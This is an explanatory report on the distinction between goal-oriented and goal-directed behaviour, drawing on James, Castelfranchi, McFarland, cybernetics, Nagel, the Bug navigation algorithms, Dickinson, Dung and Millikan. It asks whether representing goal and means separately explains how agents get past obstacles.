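# Goal-Oriented and Goal-Directed Behaviour: Does Representing Goal and Means Separately Explain How Agents Overcome Obstacles?

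## What is the difference between behaviour oriented toward a goal and behaviour directed at it?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that an agent produces because it represents both an outcome it seeks and what its actions lead to. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists contrast it with behaviour that merely tends to reach some end state, as a plant's growth tends to bring its leaves into the light, although the plant need not represent that end. The two can look alike until something gets in the way. A person who finds the front door locked tries the back door, while a wind-up toy that meets a wall keeps pushing against it. One explanation is that the person represents the goal (getting indoors) separately from the means (the front door), and so keeps the goal when the means is lost.

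### James's filings, bubbles and frogs

The distinction is older than the terms now used for it. James (1918) drew it in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook he finished in 1890, by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings near a magnet fly to it and stick. If a card covers the poles, the filings keep pressing against the card and never pass round its edge. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall goes up he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it reaches the magnet depends on accidents, whereas for Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can change without limit.

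A comparison of air bubbles with a frog shows the same difference. Air bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. Under an inverted jar full of water, they rise and lodge beneath its closed end, though a short descent to the rim would free them. A live frog in the same position also swims straight up and hits the glass, but it then explores restlessly until it happens to go back down, passes under the rim and reaches the air.

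James concluded from these contrasts that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them are the criterion for the presence of mind. He explained such behaviour by proposing that, in an intelligent agent, the idea of an end that does not yet exist works together with present conditions to determine what the agent does. When conditions change, the agent therefore changes its activity but keeps the same end. The criterion concerns what an observer can see, while the explanation concerns what happens inside the animal, so an animal might meet the criterion even if the explanation is not true of it.

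James's own chapter describes an awkward case. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often wipes with the left one instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery could not do this, because each trigger in a machine produces only its own response, so a machine for wiping with the right leg should just wave the stump in the air. James noted that the frog sometimes does just wave the stump. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres often escaped from under a glass bell much as intact frogs do, and he ascribed intelligence to the lower parts of the brain.

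James declined to rule on whether these writers had reasoned well. In his next chapter he described the wiping movements as almost machine-like in their regularity and attributed them to arrangements of cells and fibres in the spinal cord. He also conceded that an outside observer might be unable to tell automatic acts from voluntary ones, because both suit their ends equally well. That seems right. A spinal cord in which continuing irritation sets off one leg and then the other would produce the same wiping with no representation of a clean knee. The intact frog under the jar may need little more than a persistent urge and movements that vary. James's comparison therefore shows that Romeo and the filings behave differently at an obstacle, but it does not establish what produces their behaviour.

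### Goals, means and four kinds of obstacle

A goal is an outcome that a system tends toward or seeks. A goal representation is an internal state that stands for that outcome and helps control action. In their slides *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) gave a similar definition: an internal representation of a state of the world, formed in advance, whose function is to steer the agent's behaviour toward bringing that state about. They added that the representation need only have the potential to steer behaviour this way. For example, people who want a sunny day have that goal even if they can't do anything about the weather.

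A means is whatever brings the outcome about, whether a single action, a tool or a route. A means representation is an internal state that stands for what an action brings about, such as a map of the neighbourhood or a learned link between pressing a switch and the light coming on. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, warned against taking "representation" to mean a proposition or a piece of knowledge. An image of how a movement should feel at its end can represent a goal, and an animal without language could have such an image. A goal representation differs from a belief in how it guides action, since the belief that a door is open describes the door's current state, while the goal of having it open represents a state that does not yet hold.

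An obstacle is anything that keeps a system's usual behaviour from reaching the goal. Different kinds of obstacle require different responses, so an agent that copes with one kind may fail at another.

- **Disturbance:** something pushes the system off course, and its usual rule corrects the error. A gust of wind moves a cyclist toward the kerb and she steers back.
- **Blocked route:** the usual means stops working while another known means remains. A commuter finds the station closed and takes the bus he sometimes uses on Sundays.
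- **Detour:** the way to the goal first leads away from it. A walker sees a café across the river and has to turn her back on it to reach the bridge.
- **Unsolved obstacle:** the agent knows no means that will work and must find a new one. A tenant without a key, a neighbour or an open window has to think of a way in that he has never tried.

These kinds of obstacle overlap. The walker faces a blocked route as well as a detour if she already knows the bridge well, but she may have to search for it. James's frog apparently does not know its detour beforehand. His Romeo faces a blocked route if he has climbed walls before and an unsolved obstacle if he has not, and James does not say which. This matters for any explanation that appeals to stored means, because an agent can fall back on a second means only if it already has one.

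### Castelfranchi's distinction

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, turned James's account of what happens inside the agent into a definition. In his 2011 slides, he called stimulus-response agents, which react to each input with a fixed output, goal-oriented but not goal-directed. Their behaviour serves an end, but nothing inside them represents it. In what he called real agents, the goal regulates behaviour from within. Such an agent responds to a stimulus according to how it bears on the goal. If the situation already satisfies the goal, the agent does nothing; otherwise, it acts. Its behaviour depends partly on an anticipated outcome, which is absent from its surroundings.

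The slides state the distinction briefly, and Castelfranchi listed it among the topics he was putting aside. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) gave more of the argument in slightly different words, reserving "goal" for an objective that the agent represents and "function" for an end that it does not. On his account, a function is an effect of a behaviour that feeds back on it and keeps it going, through natural selection, learning or social life. A function can thus explain why a behaviour exists without helping to steer any particular performance of it.

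Castelfranchi placed anticipatory classifiers between goal-oriented and goal-directed behaviour. An anticipatory classifier is a rule with three parts: a condition, an action, and an expected result. When the condition occurs, the agent acts, and the rule grows stronger if the expected result follows and weaker if it does not. A driver who brakes by habit and expects the car to slow is an example. The driver anticipates an outcome, but the condition selects the action, and the expectation only affects the rule's strength afterwards. In goal-driven control, the agent starts with the goal. It compares the goal with the world and, if they do not match, looks for an action that would reduce the mismatch. Castelfranchi took this order from the TOTE model (test, operate, test, exit) of the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram, in which an agent tests for a mismatch, acts on it, tests again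 and stops when the mismatch has gone.

The two forms of control should differ in how they handle an obstacle. When a classifier's action fails to produce the expected result, the rule loses strength, but it does not specify another action to the same end. In Castelfranchi's example of switching between the two forms, an experienced driver stops at a red light automatically. If an ambulance sounds its siren behind, the routine no longer suits the situation, and the driver has to form an intention and decide. The same person uses both forms of control within a minute, which is a reason to classify the control of particular behaviours rather than whole creatures. Even a deliberate act such as opening a door consists of smaller movements, like bending the fingers or shifting the feet, that nobody intends individually.

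From here on, this report uses "goal-oriented" as Castelfranchi did in 2011, for behaviour that tends to reach an end state which the system need not represent. It uses "goal-directed" more strictly than he did, for behaviour that requires representations of both the goal and the effects of actions. A thermostat shows why the second requirement is useful. Its setting helps control the boiler and arguably represents a temperature, so on a generous reading the thermostat has a goal representation. But nothing in it represents what the boiler does, so it keeps signalling for heat even if the boiler breaks.

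### McFarland's three categories

The animal behaviourist David McFarland drew a finer distinction between goal-achieving, goal-seeking and goal-directed behaviour. As the terms are usually explained, a goal-achieving system changes what it does once it reaches the goal, but whether it gets there depends largely on circumstances. An example is an animal that wanders until it comes upon food and then stops. A goal-seeking system moves toward an end because of the forces acting on it or the way it is built, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Only goal-directed behaviour is guided by an explicit representation of the goal. In Castelfranchi's terms, goal-achieving and goal-seeking behaviour are both goal-oriented.

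McFarland was sceptical that any behaviour falls under the taxonomy's last heading. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (Montefiore and Noble, 1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, he questioned whether the study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour at all. The philosopher Alan Montefiore took nearly the opposite view, that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without such concepts. The debate grew out of two decades of seminars in Oxford. In their introduction, the editors report that the participants failed to find a way to classify any piece of behaviour as goal-directed or not, even from the most detailed observation, a result that bears on James's criterion. The editors suggested that more scientific information might be needed, or that intentionality might not lie in observable forms of behaviour, or in particular feedback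 loops, at all.

That is a strong reason to distrust classifying behaviour by observation alone, but a weaker reason to give up the distinction, because experimenters can also intervene. They can make the outcome worthless, or remove one means and leave another in place, and then observe what the animal does. The two accounts may predict different behaviour in these cases.

### An unsettled vocabulary

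Readers will have trouble applying this terminology to the wider literature, because many authors use "goal-oriented" and "goal-directed" as synonyms. In a 1988 passage reproduced on the readers' website 1000Kitap, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr called migration, courtship and the development of the organism goal-directed and, in the same sentence, spoke of their goal orientation. An embryo's development reaches its end very reliably, but few people would say that the embryo represents that end. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, likewise applied "goal-directedness" to the cybernetic or "system-property" theory of goals, which has behaviourist roots and became popular in the twentieth century.

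Paglieri and Castelfranchi used "goal-oriented" in the opposite sense, for actions directed at realising a specific state of the world. On the same slide, they defined a goal as an internal representation. Castelfranchi therefore applied the term to represented goals in 2006 and to unrepresented ones in 2011. In *On Having a Goal*, Ramnerö and Törneke (2014) asked whether a goal is a representation or a form of behaviour. They approached the question from behaviour analysis, a tradition that explains conduct by its history and consequences.

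Some of the confusion comes from ordinary speech. In *Intentions and Goals*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, observed that people say a car seems determined not to start even though they know it has no intentions. His earlier *Difference-Engines*, from *The Society of Mind*, listed what people expect of something with a goal, including that when an obstacle diverts it, it seems to remove the obstacle, go round it or turn it to advantage. The list describes what prompts people to speak of goals, and a headless frog wiping acid off its knee could prompt them too.

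Other authors make roughly the same distinction under other names. Some distinguish implicit from explicit goal-directedness. The philosopher Leonard Dung separates a minimal kind from a high-level kind, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea contrasts outcome-directed with goal-directed behaviour.

| Vocabulary | Reaches an end it need not represent | A representation of the end controls behaviour |
|---|---|---|
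| Castelfranchi, 2011 | goal-oriented | goal-directed |
| Castelfranchi, 2022 | serves a function | goal-driven |
| McFarland | goal-achieving, goal-seeking | goal-directed |
| Implicit and explicit | implicitly goal-directed | explicitly goal-directed |
| Dung | minimal | high-level |
| Shea | outcome-directed | goal-directed |

The rows match only approximately. Each allows for systems that reach ends without representing them, but the rows differ in how much a system must represent to qualify for the stronger label, and in particular whether it must also represent its means.

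### The claim

Paglieri and Castelfranchi supplied a compact way to see why representing the means might matter. They treated an intention as a compound of a target, which is what the agent wants to achieve, and a vehicle, which is the action or plan that will achieve it. An agent intends at some future time to bring about p, on their analysis, if and only if three conditions hold together:

C-GOAL(p) & C-GOAL(A) & Bel(A is a means to p)

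Here C-GOAL(p) means that the agent has chosen p as a goal, C-GOAL(A) means that it has chosen to do action A, and the last term means that it believes A will bring about p. For the person at the locked door, p is being indoors and A is going through the front door. The lock makes the belief false and removes the reason for doing A, but it leaves C-GOAL(p) unchanged. The claim that separate representation explains how agents overcome obstacles generalises from cases like this one, and it has three steps.

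1. **Separate representations let the goal survive the failure of a means.** An agent that represents the two apart can give up the front door without giving up getting in. Survival is not automatic, however. In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's scheme an agent stops pursuing a goal that it believes impossible, so a person who concludes from one locked door that nobody can enter the house will go away. Cost can have the same effect, if every other way in would mean breaking a window.

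2. **A surviving goal lets the agent choose another means.** The goal gives the agent something against which to judge the alternatives: the back door leads indoors and the garden gate does not. The agent must also represent at least one alternative, or be able to discover one. A person who still wants to get in but knows of no other entrance is in the position of the tenant without a key, and holding on to the goal will not by itself produce a plan.

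3. **This explains why some agents overcome obstacles and others do not.** Here the claim goes beyond describing how an agent with separate representations would behave. It says that the separation accounts for the success of actual animals, people and machines, and that agents without it fail where those agents succeed. Someone could accept the first two steps and reject this one, on the ground that many agents get round obstacles by persistent trial and error or by a well-built reflex, or that "separate representation" is only another name for the flexibility it is supposed to explain.

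## How far can a system get without representing both goal and means?

### A thermostat and a bacterium

A system can correct many errors without representing what its own actions do. The simplest way is feedback control, in which the system measures how far its present state is from a set state and acts to reduce the difference. A household thermostat does this in a repeating cycle:

1. A sensor measures the room's temperature, say 18 °C.
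2. The thermostat compares this with its setting, say 20 °C, and finds an error of 2 °C.
3. If the room is more than half a degree too cold, a switch turns the boiler on.
4. The room warms, the sensor measures again, and the switch turns the boiler off when the room is half a degree too warm.

If somebody opens a window, the room cools, the error grows and the boiler comes on. The thermostat does not identify the open window and does not need to, because the same rule corrects the cold whatever its cause. But it can do this only within the boiler's power. In a hard frost, the room may lose more heat through the window than the boiler supplies, and the thermostat has no way to get the window shut.

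The bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves toward food without even a stored setting. It swims in runs of about a second, and between runs it tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a more or less random direction. It can't steer, but as it swims, its receptors in effect compare the concentration of a nutrient over the last second or so with the concentration over the few seconds before. If the concentration has been rising, the cell tends to tumble later, so runs toward food last longer than runs away from it. Over many runs, the cell drifts toward higher concentrations.

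In chemotaxis, a cell moves toward food by comparing the present concentration with the recent one. Chemical changes to its receptors provide the short memory this requires. No state of the cell represents the place where food is richest or a route to it. If a current carries the cell sideways, it starts moving toward higher concentrations again from wherever it ends up.

### Purpose as the correction of error

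In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed that purpose in general is control by feedback. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work, which Pickering describes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* as an attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. The three men conceded that this was vague and sought precision in negative feedback, where the remaining error controls what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo counts as purposeful, but a clock does not because its movement tends toward no final condition.

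On this account, a system overcomes an obstacle by cancelling an error. Some systems do this in advance. A cat, for example, runs toward where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. Feedback can also produce errors. If a light-seeking machine overshoots a moving lamp, the stronger signal swings it back too far the other way, and the swings may grow until it misses the lamp. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

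An agent can also pursue a goal that doesn't exist. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses the example of a salmon trying to return to a home stream that has dried up to argue that goal-directedness can't be defined by feedback alone. The stream sends no signals, so the fish has no error relative to it to correct.

A defender of feedback could reply that living things rarely respond to the goal itself. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, show this for blood clotting. Platelets respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a wound exposes, and have no receptor for injury itself. Hill and colleagues call such a feature a marker and point out that mistakes and mimicry are possible because different things can have similar markers. A salmon might likewise steer by cues that remain after the stream has gone. There would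 still be feedback, but the fish would be correcting its error relative to those cues, and the feedback loop would give no reason to say that its goal is the stream. Okasha concludes that theorists would do better to look for an inner state that represents the goal, although he doubts that they will find one in every process that biologists have called goal-directed.

### Many paths to one state

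The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that goal-directed systems could be identified by two features of their behaviour alone. A system is plastic if it can reach the same state along alternative paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if it adjusts, within limits, to whatever threatens to keep it from that state, and on his view this adjustment is how a system overcomes an obstacle. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates both features with a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

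However, a marble in a bowl also has both features. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it returns there if pushed. Nagel replied that in a genuinely goal-directed system, the disturbance and the correction are independent except for how the system connects them. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

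Bedau answered that the marble also passes this test, because if somebody shatters the bowl, pushing the marble no longer produces a force that returns it. He answered other versions of Nagel's condition with increasingly strange pendulums. One has a steel bob above a magnet, so two independent forces pull it back to its resting position, yet nobody would say that adding a magnet gives a pendulum a goal.

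Bedau proposed that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If the same marble and bowl formed an animal's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system. This may well settle which systems count as goal-directed. But as Bedau says, the marble moves the same way in both cases, so value can't explain how a system gets past an obstacle.

Nagel's definition of plasticity also doesn't distinguish between reaching the same end from different starting points and taking a second route after the first one fails. The marble can only do the first. It can reach the bottom of the bowl by many paths because it can start from many places, but from any one place and speed it has a single path, and if a ridge stops it, it doesn't take another.

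Defenders of implicit goal-directedness, a purely causal notion, have refined Nagel's approach without adding any representation of the goal. A mechanical chicken that always pecks the same spot will hit a grain that happens to lie there, and on a single trial it might pass for a real chicken. If the grain is moved, only the real chicken hits it. The real chicken's pecking is directed at the grain because its responses converge on the grain across a range of conditions, and whether it also represents the grain is a separate question. It overcomes an obstacle if its responses still converge on the grain when the obstacle is present.

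This approach depends on claims about what a system would do if conditions changed, and Tugby argues that reductive accounts of goal-directedness face the same difficulties as reductive accounts of dispositions. In a stock example, a fragile glass in thick packing would survive a fall but is still fragile. Similarly, a chicken in a stiff collar might miss every grain while still aiming at them. Tugby gives up the reduction and treats goal-directedness as a real power. Someone who wants to keep the causal account can instead specify which conditions count. Impossible goals are harder to accommodate. No system's behaviour converges on a perpetual motion machine, so an inventor trying to build one probably has to represent it.

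### Fields and attractors

Babcock and McShea's field theory, in *Agency as Internal Control*, holds that goal-directed behaviour occurs when a small entity moves within a larger, external field that guides it. A dung beetle, for example, has to get its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it. It uses the polarised light of the sky to keep its course over stones and through grass. When experimenters blocked beetles' view of the sky with small headshields, the beetles could no longer find their way away from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that a stored series of steps would be useless after the first stumble, whereas the sky is there wherever the beetle ends up. In their view, a system overcomes an obstacle when the field puts it back on course.

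But people often seem to direct themselves, as when a woman swims out from a beach to escape the noise of children. Babcock and McShea reply that fields can also lie inside an organism, where a large pattern of brain activity (her wish for quiet) may surround and direct a smaller centre that controls movement. If a rip current carried her out instead, the field directing her would be external, and she would not be acting as an agent. They accept that a rock falling down a well is also minimally goal-directed.

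The theory is consistent, but it overstates the sky's role. Polarised light looks much the same whether the dung pile is to the beetle's left or right, so the beetle can't tell from the light alone which way leads away from the pile. It has to store some bearing relative to the light, though a bearing is much less than a map. Babcock and McShea themselves mention research linking particular neurons to "celestial snapshots".

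In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama identify goals with attractors, states that a changing system tends toward from a range of starting points. The bottom of the marble's bowl is an attractor. On their account, nothing needs to encode the goal explicitly. For an agent, they prefer the image of a ball that deforms an elastic sheet as it rolls, because an agent's actions change the conditions for its later actions.

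They raise the main objection themselves, which is that if a goal is just an attractor, no agent can fail, because wherever it ends up is by definition its goal. The chief goal of every living thing would then be to die. They reply that goals are transient attractors, which disappear when the agent satisfies them and are replaced by others. They also set conditions on the whole course of an action. The action must be directed at the goal when it begins, the agent must be able to modify it along the way, and what happens after it ends must depend on whether it succeeded. An agent that fails might adjust its action, try a different one or turn to another goal, but if it blindly repeats the same action, it wasn't pursuing a goal.

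Barandiaran and Rama distinguish compensating for a perturbation from adopting an alternative strategy, two abilities that Nagel's "plasticity" covered together. This is roughly the difference between correcting a disturbance and getting past a blocked route. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale, fails to find it in the fridge, the pantry and a nearby shop, and then gets it at a café. The account describes the guest well, but it doesn't say what enables her to switch. Barandiaran and Rama allow that the readiness to switch could consist of dispositions, of representations of possible states, or of what their own school of thought calls virtualities. Someone who believes in separate representations of goal and means could therefore accept their whole description and still claim that those representations explain the switch.

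### The U-shaped barrier

An example shows why compensating is not enough. A robot starts 10 metres due west of a target. It always takes the small step that most reduces its distance to the target, and stops if no step would reduce it. Eight metres along, a thin wall six metres wide crosses the robot's path. A four-metre arm runs back west from each end of the wall, so the barrier forms a U that opens toward the robot.

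The robot goes in through the mouth and reaches the middle of the back wall, 2 metres from the target. Moving a metre along the wall in either direction would increase its distance to √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 metres, and moving a metre back the way it came would increase it to 3 metres. So it stops at this local minimum, a point closer to the target than any nearby point it can reach. James's iron filings come to rest against the card for the same reason.

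To get out, the robot has to pass the tip of one of the arms, which is √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7 metres, from the target. Its distance from the target has to more than triple before it can get there, but its rule forbids any increase. A better sensor would not help, because the robot has measured the distance correctly.

Random movement would work. Suppose the robot moves in one-metre steps along the line through the middle of the barrier. It steps away from the target with a fixed probability and otherwise toward it. If the wall blocks a step, the robot stays where it is. A standard random-walk calculation then gives the average number of steps it needs.

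| Chance that a step goes away from the target | Steps to cross 10 m of open ground | Steps from back wall to mouth, 4 m arms | Steps from back wall to mouth, 8 m arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | never gets out | never gets out |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 9,220 | about 61 million |
| 0.25 | 20 | 232 | 19,664 |
| 0.5 | no finite average | 20 | 72 |

With any randomness in its movement, the robot eventually reaches the mouth of the trap. However, it crosses open ground more slowly, and its time in the trap rises steeply with the trap's depth. When one step in four is away from the target, each extra metre of arm roughly triples the time. A robot that moves either way with equal probability gets out soonest, but only because it no longer tends toward the target. These figures underestimate the time needed to escape, since at the mouth the robot still has to wander three metres sideways or it will head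 straight back in. The bacterium's tumbles help in the same way: they can free it from a small pocket, but a deep one could hold it for a very long time.

### Getting round without a map

Random movement is not the only remedy. In 1987 Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov published two rules, which roboticists call the Bug algorithms, that take a robot round obstacles it has never met before. The robot is a point moving in a plane. It stores the coordinates of the target, always has its own exact position, and detects an obstacle only by touching it. The obstacles stay still, each has a closed boundary of finite length, and there are only finitely many in any bounded area. The second rule, Bug2, works as follows:

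1. Move along the straight line from the start to the target.
2. On touching an obstacle, record the distance to the target, turn left and follow the wall.
3. On meeting the original line again at a point closer to the target than the recorded distance, leave the wall if the way ahead is clear and return to step 1.
4. On coming back to the point of contact without finding such a place, stop, because the target is unreachable.

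At the U-shaped barrier, the robot touches the back wall 2 metres from the target and turns left. It follows the wall for 3 metres to the corner and 4 metres back along the inside of the arm, rounds the tip, then goes 4 metres along the outside and 3 metres along the far side of the back wall. It meets its original line again, slightly closer to the target than before, and goes straight on. The robot reaches the target without a map after travelling 24 metres in total. With a map, it could have planned a route of about 12.6 metres.

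Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that each rule reaches the target whenever a path exists. Under Bug2, the robot always leaves a wall at a point closer to the target than the point where it touched the wall, and it gets closer still on the straight stretches. It therefore can't repeat a loop forever, and it can touch or leave walls at only finitely many places.

Under Bug1, the more cautious rule, the robot circles each obstacle it touches, returns by the shorter way to the boundary point nearest the target, and continues from there. If *D* is the straight-line distance from start to target and *P* is the total length of the boundaries of the obstacles that could lie in its way, the robot travels at most *D* + 1.5*P*. The U has a boundary of 28 metres, counting both sides of the thin wall, so the limit is 10 + 42 = 52 metres, and the robot travels exactly that far. Bug2 gives a shorter path here,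 but in a maze-like obstacle the robot can follow the same stretch of wall several times.

The robot certainly has a goal representation, since its stored coordinates stand for the place it is to reach and help control where it goes. If it is given new coordinates, the same rule will take it there. It is less clear that the robot has no means representation. Bug1 keeps track of the point nearest the goal that it has found and the length of the wall in each direction, which could be considered a small part of a map. Bug2 stores only a line and a distance. It does not represent where following the wall will lead, and it does not compare alternatives.

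So a stored goal and a fixed rule can solve some detours without any representation of alternative means. The rule works because following a closed boundary on a plane brings the robot back to where it started. Lumelsky and Stepanov used that fact in their proof, but the robot doesn't have to represent it. The rule fails in three dimensions, because the robot could follow the surface of a solid obstacle in infinitely many directions. Barandiaran and Rama would add that the robot has no purpose of its own, since failure has no consequences for it, but even if they are right, the robot still gets out of the U-shaped obstacle.

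### Which obstacles these systems overcome

| System | Disturbance | Blocked route | Detour | Unsolved obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Corrects it, within the boiler's power | Fails if the boiler breaks, even with a spare heater in the room | Does not arise | Fails |
| *E. coli* | Resumes the climb | No second means to turn to | Escapes small pockets by chance | Only by luck |
| Distance-reducing robot | Corrects it | Stops unless it can slide past the block | Stops at a local minimum | Fails |
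| The same robot with random steps | Corrects it, more slowly | Only by chance | By chance, very slowly in deep traps | Only by luck |
| Bug robot | Corrects it | Succeeds if it can walk round the block | Succeeds wherever a path exists in the plane | Fails if it needs anything besides walking |

All of these systems cope with disturbances, but only some can make detours. The Bug robot can, so getting round a barrier is not by itself evidence that an animal or machine represents its means. The robot can even pass some blocked routes by treating a closed road as another wall. But wall-following does not help when the alternative is a different kind of action. For example, a ring of fence might separate the robot from its target, with a closed gate that opens when somebody pulls a lever at the far end of the field. The robot would follow the fence all the way round, back to where it first touched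 it, then stop because its rule classes the target as unreachable. With an added rule for levers, it could open this gate, but engineers would have to write another rule for each new kind of means.

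## What does it mean to represent goal and means discretely?

The Bug robot has a replaceable goal but arguably does not represent means at all. Representing goal and means "discretely" must therefore require more than a replaceable goal. The word has at least four meanings, which can be illustrated by a laboratory rat that presses a lever for food pellets.

1. Presence: the rat represents both things, the food that it seeks and the fact that pressing the lever brings food.
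2. Independence: either representation can change while the other stays as it is. A rat that has eaten its fill stops seeking food but still represents what the lever does. A hungry rat with a broken lever stops expecting food from it but still seeks food.
3. Recombination: each representation can work with new partners. The goal of getting food can combine with new knowledge that pulling a chain also brings food. Knowledge of where the water spout is, which was no use to the rat while it was only hungry, can guide it when it becomes thirsty.
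4. Format: the representations are digital, with a limited number of distinct values, as numerals have, or symbolic, built from reusable parts, as sentences are.

Representing both a goal and a means is not enough to explain how an agent overcomes obstacles. Suppose a rat had a single state with the content "press the lever for food", which it could only keep or lose as a whole. The state would represent both the food and the lever, but if the lever broke and the rat lost the state, it would lose the goal too. For the goal to survive the failure of a means, the rat needs independent representations of the two, or at least a representation of the means that can change while the representation of the goal stays the same.

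Choosing another means also requires recombination, the ability to connect a goal to a different means. A rat could keep seeking food after the lever broke, but if its goal were connected only to the lever, it would not try the chain and would stay hungry. The new means may be one the rat already represents or, when it faces an obstacle it has not yet solved, one it has just discovered.

Representing goal and means discretely does not require a particular format. The rat's goal might depend on a smoothly varying hormone level, and its knowledge of the cage might be more like a picture than a sentence, but each could still change without the other. Conversely, a written list of rules such as "if the light is on, press the lever" is digital and symbolic, but it mentions neither food nor what pressing does.

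### Dickinson's and Dung's definitions

The definition of goal-directed action that psychologists use most comes from Anthony Dickinson, who studies animal learning. *Instrumental Actions*, a set of lecture notes, quotes his 2016 version. An action is goal-directed if it results from the interaction of two representations, one of the causal relationship between the action and its outcome and one of the outcome's "current incentive value, or utility". The interaction must also rationalise the action, meaning that the two representations together make it a sensible way to get the goal. The rat's two representations would be that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are worth having now. The notes match the pair with belief and desire in philosophy, and with subjective probability and preference in decision theory.

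The word "current" excludes habits. In the same notes, a habit is a link between a stimulus and an action, such as seeing the lever and pressing it, that past rewards have strengthened. The strength of the link does not depend on what the rat wants now or what it now expects pressing to do. To test whether an action is a habit, experimenters make its outcome worthless and check whether the animal stops working for it.

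For Dickinson's two representations to interact, a rat has to represent pellets specifically, not just as something good. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) make this explicit in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*. In their account, the goal-directed system represents kinds of outcome independently of how rewarding they are, so it can distinguish quenching thirst from satisfying hunger. The habit system treats both simply as events that strengthen a link. Goal and means therefore can't be represented entirely separately. Pellets have to be represented both as what pressing the lever brings and as what the rat currently values, or knowing what the lever does would never bear on what the rat wants.

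Dickinson's definition mentions two representations but doesn't explicitly require them to be independent. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung does require this, using a criterion he credits to the philosopher Patrick Butlin. In goal-directed control, a system uses independent representations of how valuable outcomes are and of how outcomes depend on actions. From these it calculates the expected value of each possible action and selects the action with the highest. In habitual control, the system learns values for the actions themselves and does not explicitly represent the valuable states they might bring about.

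Dung does not say what "independent" means in this criterion. A passage elsewhere in the paper suggests an answer, although it addresses a different question, when an animal has beliefs. Dung adopts the view of the philosophers Newen and Starzak that, for an animal to have beliefs, its informational states must be "sufficiently decoupled" from its motivational states and able to combine with different ones, to varying degrees. These two conditions correspond to independence and recombination in the list above. Newen and Starzak also require some internal structure, typically with elements for objects and properties. Dung uses these conditions to explain how an agent acts for reasons, which he treats as a dimension of agency beyond goal-directed control. An agent could therefore meet his criterion for goal-directed control without having beliefs in Newen and Starzak's sense.

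### How one signal could become two

Dickinson and Dung describe agents that already have two representations. The philosopher Ruth Millikan asked what such agents might have developed from. Her *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) begins with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list does not match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is for shopping, but in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive, and proposes that some representations are both at once. She named these after the pushmi-pullyu, the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

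Newborn rats seem to have a representation of this kind. *Some Different Ways to Think* (Millikan, 2008) reports that pups in their first few days turn and suck when they feel a nipple against the face, whether or not they are hungry. On her account, the nerve signal both describes the situation (there is a nipple here) and directs the response (suck). Because a single state does both, the pup doesn't have to infer anything. An animal with purely descriptive and purely directive representations would have to combine them by practical inference before it could use either, so Millikan considers the double-sided kind more primitive.

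A few days later, the pup sucks only when it is hungry. Millikan treats hunger as a new signal, which indicates that the pup is short of nutrition and directs it to correct the shortage. The pup can be hungry even when there is no nipple nearby. It may also detect a nipple when it is full and not suck. Millikan suggests that it then perceives an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for an opportunity for action.

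At this age, the pup has two signals that vary independently, but it has not separated goal from means. Hunger normally has its effect only by making the pup suck, and neither signal represents what sucking brings about. A means representation describes what an action does. "There is a nipple here" is a different kind of description, so Millikan's distinction between describing and directing is not the same as the distinction between means and goal. An animal could separate its goals from its perception of the present scene and still have only one fixed response for each goal.

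In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), Millikan gave a fuller account of how descriptive and directive representations become separate. In a review, Shea describes the book's last part as going step by step through stages between the honeybee's dance and human thought, including the generation of new goal states. According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of course notes, the first step is for an animal to represent the goal state of a double-sided representation, which is the state its behaviour is supposed to produce. An animal can represent everything it needs to carry out a task without representing the state in which the task is finished. Millikan thinks most animals are in this position, which is why they may repeat a behaviour many times even though it isn't working.

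The notes also attribute to her the hypothesis that animals evolved a common system for representing how things are now and how they are to be. If the grown rat can represent a pellet in the tray both as a present fact and as something to bring about, it can compare the two and, when the lever breaks, register that pressing has not produced a pellet. A common system may also explain how separation could have started. If descriptions and directions are useless until an animal can combine them, it is hard to see how either could have evolved first. Combining them should be easier if both already use the same code.

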